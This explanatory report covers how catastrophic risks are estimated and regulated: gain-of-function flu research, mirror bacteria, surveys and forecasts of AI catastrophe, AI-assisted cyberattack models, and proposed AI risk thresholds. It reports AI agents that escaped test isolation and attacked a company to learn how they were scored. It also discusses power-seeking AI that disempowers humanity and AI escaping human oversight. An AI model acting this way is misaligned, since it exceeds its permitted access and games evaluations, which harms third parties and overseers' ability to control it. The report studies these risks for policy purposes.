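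Fouchier also argued that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature. Even by his critics' estimates, a natural pandemic is far more likely than one started by any single laboratory. But the total risk grows with the number of laboratories, and *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 were doing research of this kind by 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate, 14 laboratories would together have a 0.14 to 1.4 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each year, compared with about 3 per cent for a natural pandemic.

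Both sides also had to estimate the benefits of the research. Fouchier said it would help scientists understand and predict pandemics, but also that his viruses had adapted to ferrets and would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this assumption lowers the benefit as well as the risk. If only a quarter of such strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall by three-quarters, but health officials who used the results to watch for similar natural strains would be misled three times out of four. They added that the money could pay for other flu research, so only the benefit beyond what that research would provide should count in the experiments' favor.

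### What Washington did with the numbers

On 17 October 2014, before either estimate appeared in *mBio*, the government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) attributes the decision to accidents at government laboratories. Critics had published similar calculations earlier that year, which may have contributed to the decision, but the accidents were much harder to dismiss.

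The pause was meant to give the government time for a proper assessment. The government hired Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy, for $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The study followed a framework that the government's biosecurity advisers, NSABB (2015), had approved that May. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told those advisers that his team had measured the *change* in risk when a laboratory works with an altered virus rather than a natural one.

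A comparison of this kind needs less information than an absolute estimate. Nobody had good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes or how much each precaution helps, but if these factors are the same for both viruses, they cancel when the analyst divides one risk by the other. An altered virus that is twice as likely to cause a pandemic after an accident is twice as dangerous whether accidents happen every year or every century. This was a sensible way to identify the riskiest experiments, but it could not settle the dispute between Fouchier and his critics over whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

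Other researchers extracted absolute figures anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites Gryphon's report for a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a pandemic. It doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplies by four to account for research abroad, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent. Even 0.002 per cent is hundreds of thousands of times Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory.

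In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with reviews of proposals for research likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus. The reviewers had to judge whether the benefits justified the risks, but the rules set no acceptable probability of a pandemic. A broader policy followed in 2024 and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

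President Trump issued the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. It directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. The order contains no estimate of the risk. It refers instead to COVID-19 as having "revealed the risk of such practices", although scientists still dispute whether that pandemic began in a laboratory.

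The replacement policy came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. An independent board must review experiments that have only the "potential" to produce such an outcome. Whether an experiment is banned or reviewed therefore depends on how likely a dangerous result is. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), "potential" means that experts would expect the result with a "non-trivial likelihood". Careful scientists could easily interpret that differently. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that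 even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the wording would cause confusion.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than take "the risk of prohibiting research". This is a comparative argument like the one Libby made for nuclear tests, and it also included no numbers.

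The ban covers only research that the federal government pays for. Jones Day (2026) notes that banning all such work in the United States would require legislation. HHS, the health department, has asked other countries to end the research, but they are not obliged to. If a quarter of this research takes place in the United States, as *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes, and laboratories elsewhere are equally safe, ending it all there would still leave three-quarters of the risk.

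### The ban on biological weapons

In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) report finding no international rules on whether research on such pathogens should go ahead. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so it still permits a laboratory to study a dangerous virus for public health.

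The convention's negotiators had estimates of the consequences of a biological attack. In July 1969 a group of experts reported to the UN Secretary-General that a biological attack by one bomber could affect up to 100,000 square kilometres, compared with about 300 for a one-megaton nuclear bomb. A 1970 World Health Organization report estimated that a single aircraft attacking a city could kill roughly 100,000 people.

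The UN and WHO estimates probably mattered less than doubts about the weapons' military value. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, before the WHO report appeared. His decision followed a review that his officials had begun before the UN report. The weapons acted slowly, depended on the weather and might infect the side that used them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon spoke of their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which is a military objection as well as a humanitarian one. The UN report had also described the effects of chemical weapons, but armies valued those more, and governments did not sign a treaty against possessing them until 1993.

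The Soviet Union evidently saw more use in biological weapons. It signed the convention, which has no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its programme.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published an appeal in *Science* asking that nobody create a mirror bacterium unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody had made, would use the opposite forms. The signatories included two Nobel laureates and Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Inglesby also signed, ten years after his calculation with Lipsitch.

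Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists argued that a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without provoking much of a defence. The viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check would probably be unable to attack it. If it became established in soil or water, nobody could remove it. The scientists concluded that it could probably find enough food to survive, even though much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness. They thought creating one was at least a decade away.

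The appeal gave no probability that someone would create a mirror bacterium, that it would escape or that it would survive. Such probabilities would be hard to estimate because mirror bacteria do not exist and so have no accident record. The scientists instead described a harm that might be nearly unlimited and irreversible, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to go ahead. The trade-off also favoured them far more than it had favoured the critics of flu research. Chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without a mirror organism, so the ban would sacrifice little. If so little is lost through restraint, even a very small chance of such a disaster justifies it, and there is less need to argue about how small that chance is.

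The appeal drew an unusually quick response. Scientists discussed it at conferences at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. That year UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. Some researchers worried about the scope of any restriction. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued that rules should distinguish his kind of work from building a living cell, as the appeal had done.

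A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 includes the "creation of mirror organisms" among the dangerous experiments that federal money may not support. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist and long-standing critic of Fouchier's experiments, called this "excellent" and in line with what many signatories had wanted. Since the policy also encourages other countries to end dangerous gain-of-function research, the United States is in effect asking them not to create mirror organisms either. No treaty yet forbids laboratories from making them for peaceful research.

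## How the probability of an AI catastrophe is estimated and disputed

AI researchers often estimate the probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe, whereas the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria gave no probability of disaster. Neither group had a past catastrophe to base an estimate on. The AI researchers' estimates, given in surveys, forecasting tournaments and interviews, range from less than one in a million to near certainty.

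### What the figures refer to

Estimates vary partly because people are answering different questions. *Extinction* means humans die out. *Permanent disempowerment* means humans lose control of their future for good, perhaps to AI systems with goals of their own, even if no one dies. Other questions concern mass death or economic damage.

The table shows how much the estimates depend on which outcome is being forecast. The superforecasters' figures come from a 2022 tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and from the institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The last row comes from AI Impacts, an American research group.

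| Outcome caused by AI | By when | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Superforecasters, 2026 | 70% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% |
| Extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
| Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | no date | AI researchers, 2024 | 10% |

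One person could hold the first three views without contradiction. Michael Aird, who collected such figures in a database, warned in *Existential risk from AI survey results* that most of them "aren't directly comparable", but he compared them anyway, as people usually do.

People also confuse the periods that estimates cover. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which had about four years left.

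Even careful expert panels give estimates that are hard to reconcile. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They gave each of 18 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a 25 per cent chance of an event by 2031 that killed just 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage. The 18 risks surely overlap, and they include slow harms such as unemployment, which can cost $100 billion without any single event. This probably explains some of the gap, but may not explain all of it.

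### Asking thousands of researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third survey, which 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences answered in 2023. The median chance they gave of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

Some respondents instead saw a version that asked only about catastrophes resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. This was higher than the median for the broader question, although loss of control is one of several ways AI could cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism seems to have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

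AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), a Hungarian news article, reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. On the general question, the median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent. The doubling exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a modest share of them raise their estimates. Across all versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents answered 10 per cent or more, so the median only just reached 10.

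Researchers' expectations about timing changed more. In 2016 they thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the end of 2024 that date was 2042. When the question was about automating every *occupation* instead, the even-chance date was 2098. The survey's organisers could not fully explain the 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects of this kind among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

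Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reported critics' complaint that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who leads the surveys blames much of the criticism on misunderstandings, and partly on her group's own terse account of the 2022 survey. The critics have some support from another study, which Portfolio mentions, in which only 3 per cent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. That is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because someone can assign a 10 per cent chance to a disaster and still worry more about something nearer.

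Estimates depend at least as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 per cent among people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject and were asked nearly the same question. At a 2026 meeting of people who work on existential risk and AI safety, 59 attendees gave a median of 25 per cent by 2100. AI Impacts avoids the worst of this selection bias by writing to everyone who published at certain venues, but nine in ten did not reply. Its survey probably also reached too few staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

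A survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the basic ideas of AI safety. The results could mean that ignorance makes researchers complacent, or that people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety.

The December 2024 answers are also old for such a fast-moving field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent thought a slower pace would make them most optimistic and another 34 per cent preferred a faster one. The questions differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

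*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their agreement with the researchers' median adds little evidence, because the models learned from human writing, which includes reports of these surveys.

### Specialists against superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters to estimate the chance of various disasters, explain their reasoning and try to persuade one another, and it paid those who succeeded. The median AI specialist gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.1 per cent. The two groups differed more about AI than about any other danger. The middle 90 per cent of all estimates for extinction from AI ranged from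 less than one in a million to 37 per cent.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument in a forecasting tournament, neither side had materially moved the other. They suspect that people look for evidence to support their existing view when no result will prove them wrong for decades. Participants gave more practical explanations. Reading other people's hasty notes was tedious, replies took a week or more, and half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

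The institute then brought together 22 people from the two extremes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Again neither group moved much. They looked for questions that would be answered soon and narrow the gap, but one of the best was expected to close only about 1 of the 20 percentage points between them. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would have severe effects such as a major fall in population, extinction or very low well-being. That outcome is broader than existential catastrophe, but the answers suggest that the sceptics mostly doubted that disaster would come soon.

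By mid-2025 the organisers could score the short-term forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions, and they published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change.

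People who forecast well over three years did not hold systematically different views on long-term risk from those who forecast badly, so the superforecasters' underestimate of the speed of AI progress does not show that they were also wrong about catastrophe. It is a reason to raise their estimates of the risk somewhat, if one accepts that faster progress is more dangerous, but it is not evidence about whether people can keep a very capable system under control.

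Between 19 May and 10 June, experts on the institute's 2026 panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period. The panel treated faster AI progress as more dangerous.

| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

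To turn these into one probability, a reader needs to know how likely rapid progress is. If the chance is one in four and progress is otherwise slow, the risk by 2100 is about 4 per cent; if it is three in four, the risk is about 8 per cent. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reported a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of panel members would say in 2030 that rapid progress had occurred. Someone who is certain that 23 per cent of the panel will say so gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23 per cent chance that everyone will. The institute corrected the report after a reader complained.

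### Multiplying the steps

In a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build, at an affordable cost, AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
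| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe versions that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

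The method helps critics identify which step they dispute. Progress since 2021 has mostly affected the first two steps. Someone who now treats both as certain gets a probability of about 10 per cent from the other four, so the debate shifts to whether safety is difficult and whether people would notice and correct a failure in time.

Small disagreements about the steps change the result a lot. Raising each of the first five figures by 10 percentage points gives 12 per cent, while lowering each by 10 points gives under 2 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether the probability of the third step is 30, 40 or 50 per cent. The chain also covers only one kind of catastrophe. It excludes, for example, people deliberately using AI to make a weapon.

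Most figures in the news are even less explicit. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on which modern AI depends, used to put the chance of human extinction from AI within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance within ten years was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. At a constant rate, his earlier range is about 3 to 7 per cent per decade, so he had become more worried even though the number looks the same or lower. In the same interview he said "nobody knows how to estimate it".

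That month the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with current and former staff of the leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There is a chance of human extinction, says a former researcher at big AI laboratories") reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the odds at 10 per cent or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through personal contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some well-informed insiders are very worried, but not how common that view is inside the companies.

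Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, declines to give a percentage. He argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. The claim is conditional, so he could put the overall chance of extinction quite low if he expected governments to prevent anyone from building such AI.

### AI beside nuclear war and pandemics

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord ranked the main dangers to humanity by estimated probability. Readers of the 2022 tournament's results soon compared his estimates with the superforecasters'.

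| Hazard | Superforecasters: over a tenth of humanity dies, by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction, by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. Which danger is greater therefore depends on which outcome a government cares about. Ord also ranked AI first, but he thought engineered pathogens were 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as likely as pathogens to cause extinction. Ord's estimates include any permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, but that hardly explains the reversal.

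A ranking of hazards is most informative when the same people judge every hazard by the same method. Participants who gave high figures for AI in 2022 also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that some people are more pessimistic in general. Dividing one of a person's estimates by another removes much of that effect. In the 2026 panel, this calculation for each respondent showed that the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow.

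Comparing figures from separate studies is much less useful. In the 2024 survey on nuclear war, specialists gave a 5 per cent chance of more than 10 million deaths before 2045. AI researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline. The outcomes and time periods differ, so these figures don't imply that AI is twice as dangerous. The categories also overlap. Hinton's examples of how AI might kill everyone include designing a virus, which one study would count under AI and another under pandemics.

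### Modelling an AI-assisted cyberattack

For narrower harms, analysts have more to go on than general opinion. Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe along with its weaknesses. The analyst chooses a scenario, such as a criminal gang attacking a company with ransomware, and uses past data to estimate the harm without AI:

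yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

The analyst then breaks the attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and asks experts how much an AI model would help with each step. The experts convert the model's scores on standard tests of hacking skill into probabilities. Each gives a range to reflect their uncertainty, and a computer draws from these ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible yearly damages.

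Suppose 100 gangs each attempt ten attacks a year, each attack has five steps with a 50 per cent chance of success at each step, and a successful attack does $2 million of damage. About 3 per cent of attacks succeed, and the yearly damage is about $60 million. If AI raises the chance of success at each step to 60 per cent, nearly 8 per cent of attacks succeed and the damage rises to about $155 million. A study that applied this method to several kinds of attack found that AI increased the risk from all of them, sometimes by making attacks more likely to succeed and sometimes by letting attackers make more attempts or enabling less skilled people to attack.

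At a 2026 workshop, 22 experts discussed what such models lack. Most models treat the steps as independent, which is rarely justified and can cause large errors. For example, an AI that writes good malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose an AI's chance of success is either 90 per cent at every step or 30 per cent at every step, and the two are equally likely. The average for each step is 60 per cent, so treating five steps as independent gives an 8 per cent chance of completing them all, but the correct figure is about 30 per cent. Representing these links properly is laborious, since ten quantities have 45 pairs that might be related.

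Workshop participants also found the data inadequate. Test scores can show that a model has a skill, but not how often criminals will use it or how defenders will respond. Incident records rarely include whether the attackers used AI. As AI becomes an ordinary tool, researchers will also lose the baseline of attacks carried out without it. Few experts understand both hacking and AI, so some analysts use language models in place of experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is circular.

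Since no model can include every scenario, the participants thought many of today's estimates are lower bounds. This is a serious drawback for a regulator who wants assurance that a system is safe. It matters less for choosing between precautions, because two models can disagree about the total damage and still agree on which precaution prevents most of it. The same was true of the fault tree for accidental nuclear war.

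The risk of cyberattack is easier to estimate than the risk of AI systems escaping human control, for which there is no catalogue like ATT&CK and there are no past catastrophes to check a model against. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) compares the task to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. A nuclear engineer can work out a reactor's failure rate from its pumps and valves, but an AI model has no such parts and may fail in ways its designers never considered. Under the paper's method, assessors therefore give their estimates in broad bands, such as a factor of ten, and keep a written record of their assumptions.

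### Whether policy should rest on these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call forecasts of extinction by AI "highly misleading". Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from theory. Narayanan and Kapoor see neither suitable past events nor an adequate theory for extinction by AI, so they regard the forecasts as personal judgement expressed as a number. They add that a liberal government owes people a justification they can examine before it restricts what they may do.

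Analysts now have at least one relevant past event to study. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a test attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Analysts can begin to count such incidents, as they count false alarms of nuclear attack, but it is just as hard to judge how close each one came to a catastrophe, and an attack on one company is far less severe than extinction.

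Forecasts of rare events are also nearly impossible to score, as the eighty years without a nuclear war showed. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, written by someone who normally trusts forecasting sites, cites a literature review that found no good evidence on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting.

The most damaging evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute itself, which found that the public's estimates of the chance of extinction fell by six orders of magnitude when it asked for odds ("1 in ...") rather than a percentage. The format influences the answer because people mostly see percentages between 5 and 95, and see long odds mostly in lotteries. An employee of the institute replied that specialists and superforecasters would be less susceptible, which is plausible, but a critic pointed out that even a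 much smaller effect could turn 2 per cent into 1 in 50,000.

Selection may have affected the tournament as well as the surveys. In 2022, 42 per cent of the specialists and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

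In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, defends forecasting by arguing that decision-makers rely on forecasts anyway, whether or not they state them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have to set priorities, and mention that no government worries much about an alien invasion. That example somewhat undermines their case, because officials who dismiss aliens but prepare for pandemics are roughly judging probabilities with little more theory than AI forecasters have.

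A wide range of estimates can still be informative. The sceptics in the 22-person study put the risk at 0.12 per cent, which is 400 times the limit of three in a million that Pearl Buck attributed to Arthur Compton. If either the sceptics or the worried group are roughly right, the risk is too large to ignore, and the two groups need not agree on a figure to support cheap precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that 0.12 per cent is as much a guess as 20 per cent. Their objection is strongest against expensive measures, because whether those are justified depends on which guess one accepts.

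Justifying expensive measures also requires an estimate of how far they would reduce the risk, and there is much less research on that. The 2026 panel's figures put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 8 percentage points lower if progress is slow, but a world where progress happens to be slow may differ in many ways from one where governments hold it back. The Delphi study of 272 experts came closer to providing an estimate, because it asked them to rate each risk again assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions. The number of risks with a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 fell from 18 to 5. The remaining five included cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities in the AI systems themselves, and the concentration of power.

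## Proposed limits on AI and the thresholds they use

Proposals for governments to restrict advanced AI would limit the probability of a catastrophe, the capabilities of AI systems, or the amount of computation developers use to train them. A limit on probability addresses the danger most directly, but nobody can measure that probability reliably. Computation is much easier to measure but only loosely related to the danger.

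### A maximum probability of catastrophe

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how companies and regulators could set acceptable-risk thresholds for AI, as regulators do for reactors and aircraft. A regulator might, for example, forbid the release of a model that raised the chance of someone acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points. A company that has to state its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. The company can also compare different hazards in the same units and spend its safety budget where the money prevents the most harm.

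Limits in other industries vary too widely to give much guidance on what number to choose for AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ran from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A limit also needs a defined scope, such as a single company or the whole industry. If twenty AI companies each accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, the combined chance is about 1 in 500 a year.

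*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which the physicist Max Tegmark co-wrote, calls the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control the "Compton constant". The name refers to the limit Arthur Compton supposedly set on the chance of igniting the atmosphere. The paper gives that limit as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's article. Researchers would estimate the constant by measuring how reliably weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones.

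The paper adds that a small risk can become large if people take it repeatedly. Suppose each attempt to oversee a powerful system has a 3 in 100,000 chance of ending in permanent loss of control. With one attempt a month, the chance of losing control within ten years is about 0.4 per cent, but with one a day it is about 10 per cent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists measuring the reliability of such oversight as a task for future research, so the probability of failure per attempt is not yet ready to be used in a treaty.

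In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that this is not enough, because an officer may believe a false warning from an AI system. It suggests that states commit to keeping the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below, for instance, 1 in 10 million a year. Each state could then design its command system as it liked, provided it met the target.

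To check the figure, a state would draw an event tree, which traces the possible consequences of an initial failure. Suppose an AI system reports a non-existent attack once a year. If other sensors fail to correct 1 in 1,000 of these reports, officers accept 1 in 100 of the uncorrected reports, and a leader launches in response to 1 in 100 of those accepted, the yearly chance of a mistaken launch is 1 in 10 million. If the officers have come to trust the system and accept half of the uncorrected reports, the chance is fifty times higher.

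The proposed ceiling is far below published estimates for existing command systems. The median in the fault tree by Barrett and colleagues, 0.9 per cent a year for the United States and Russia, is 90,000 times as high. Even the superforecasters' 0.02 per cent, for inadvertent detonations worldwide, is 2,000 times as high. If either estimate is roughly right, today's systems may exceed the limit even without AI. Saltini and Pan concede that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate.

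No one seems well placed to certify a numerical risk estimate. A nuclear state would have to show its rivals how its warning and launch procedures work, which would help them plan an attack. For commercial AI, Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about the people who might misuse them. A company that needs a low risk estimate to release a product also has an incentive to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, and perhaps different assessors for each step towards a disaster, but a regulator might still have to make its own estimate. These precautions help reduce bias but do not supply the missing data. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

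### Capabilities and "meaningful uplift"

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks with thresholds based on capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Under these frameworks, a company should add safeguards before a model crosses a threshold. Koessler and colleagues found that the companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so.

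Campaigners for "red lines" want governments to set the same limits for every developer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives examples of capabilities an agreement might restrict, such as copying itself without human help or doing a large share of today's intellectual work. Finke notes that nobody has yet defined levels of capability in a way that would withstand deliberate evasion. Governments might also disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to give up.

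"Meaningful uplift", for example, is hard to define. Uplift is the extra help that a model gives to someone trying to cause harm. Suppose researchers ask 100 novices to complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles making a weapon, using only the internet, and ask another 100 to do it with both the internet and an AI model. Two people succeed in the first group and five in the second. The second group's success rate is more than double the first's, but the difference is only three percentage points and could easily be due to chance. The company could call this uplift meaningful or not, and an inspector would struggle to prove it wrong.

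The result also depends on what researchers compare the model with. Koessler and colleagues say it is unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems already on the market. Suppose it does, and each new model raises the success rate by one percentage point over the last. No single release would look meaningful, but ten releases would raise the rate by ten points. Including models that competitors are expected to release would be worse, because each company could then justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

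Tests for dangerous capabilities are immature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that small changes to the wording of a question can greatly change a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous capability. The British government's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The paper also describes Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than guiding a novice through making a weapon. He recommends designing tests that would persuade policymakers to pause development, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Such a trial would measure "uplift", but somebody would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

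Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed a treaty on AI, would instead require developers to provide evidence that their systems are safe. The burden of proof matters because the evidence is so often inconclusive. A developer that has to prove safety must stop after an inconclusive test, whereas it could continue if regulators had to prove danger.

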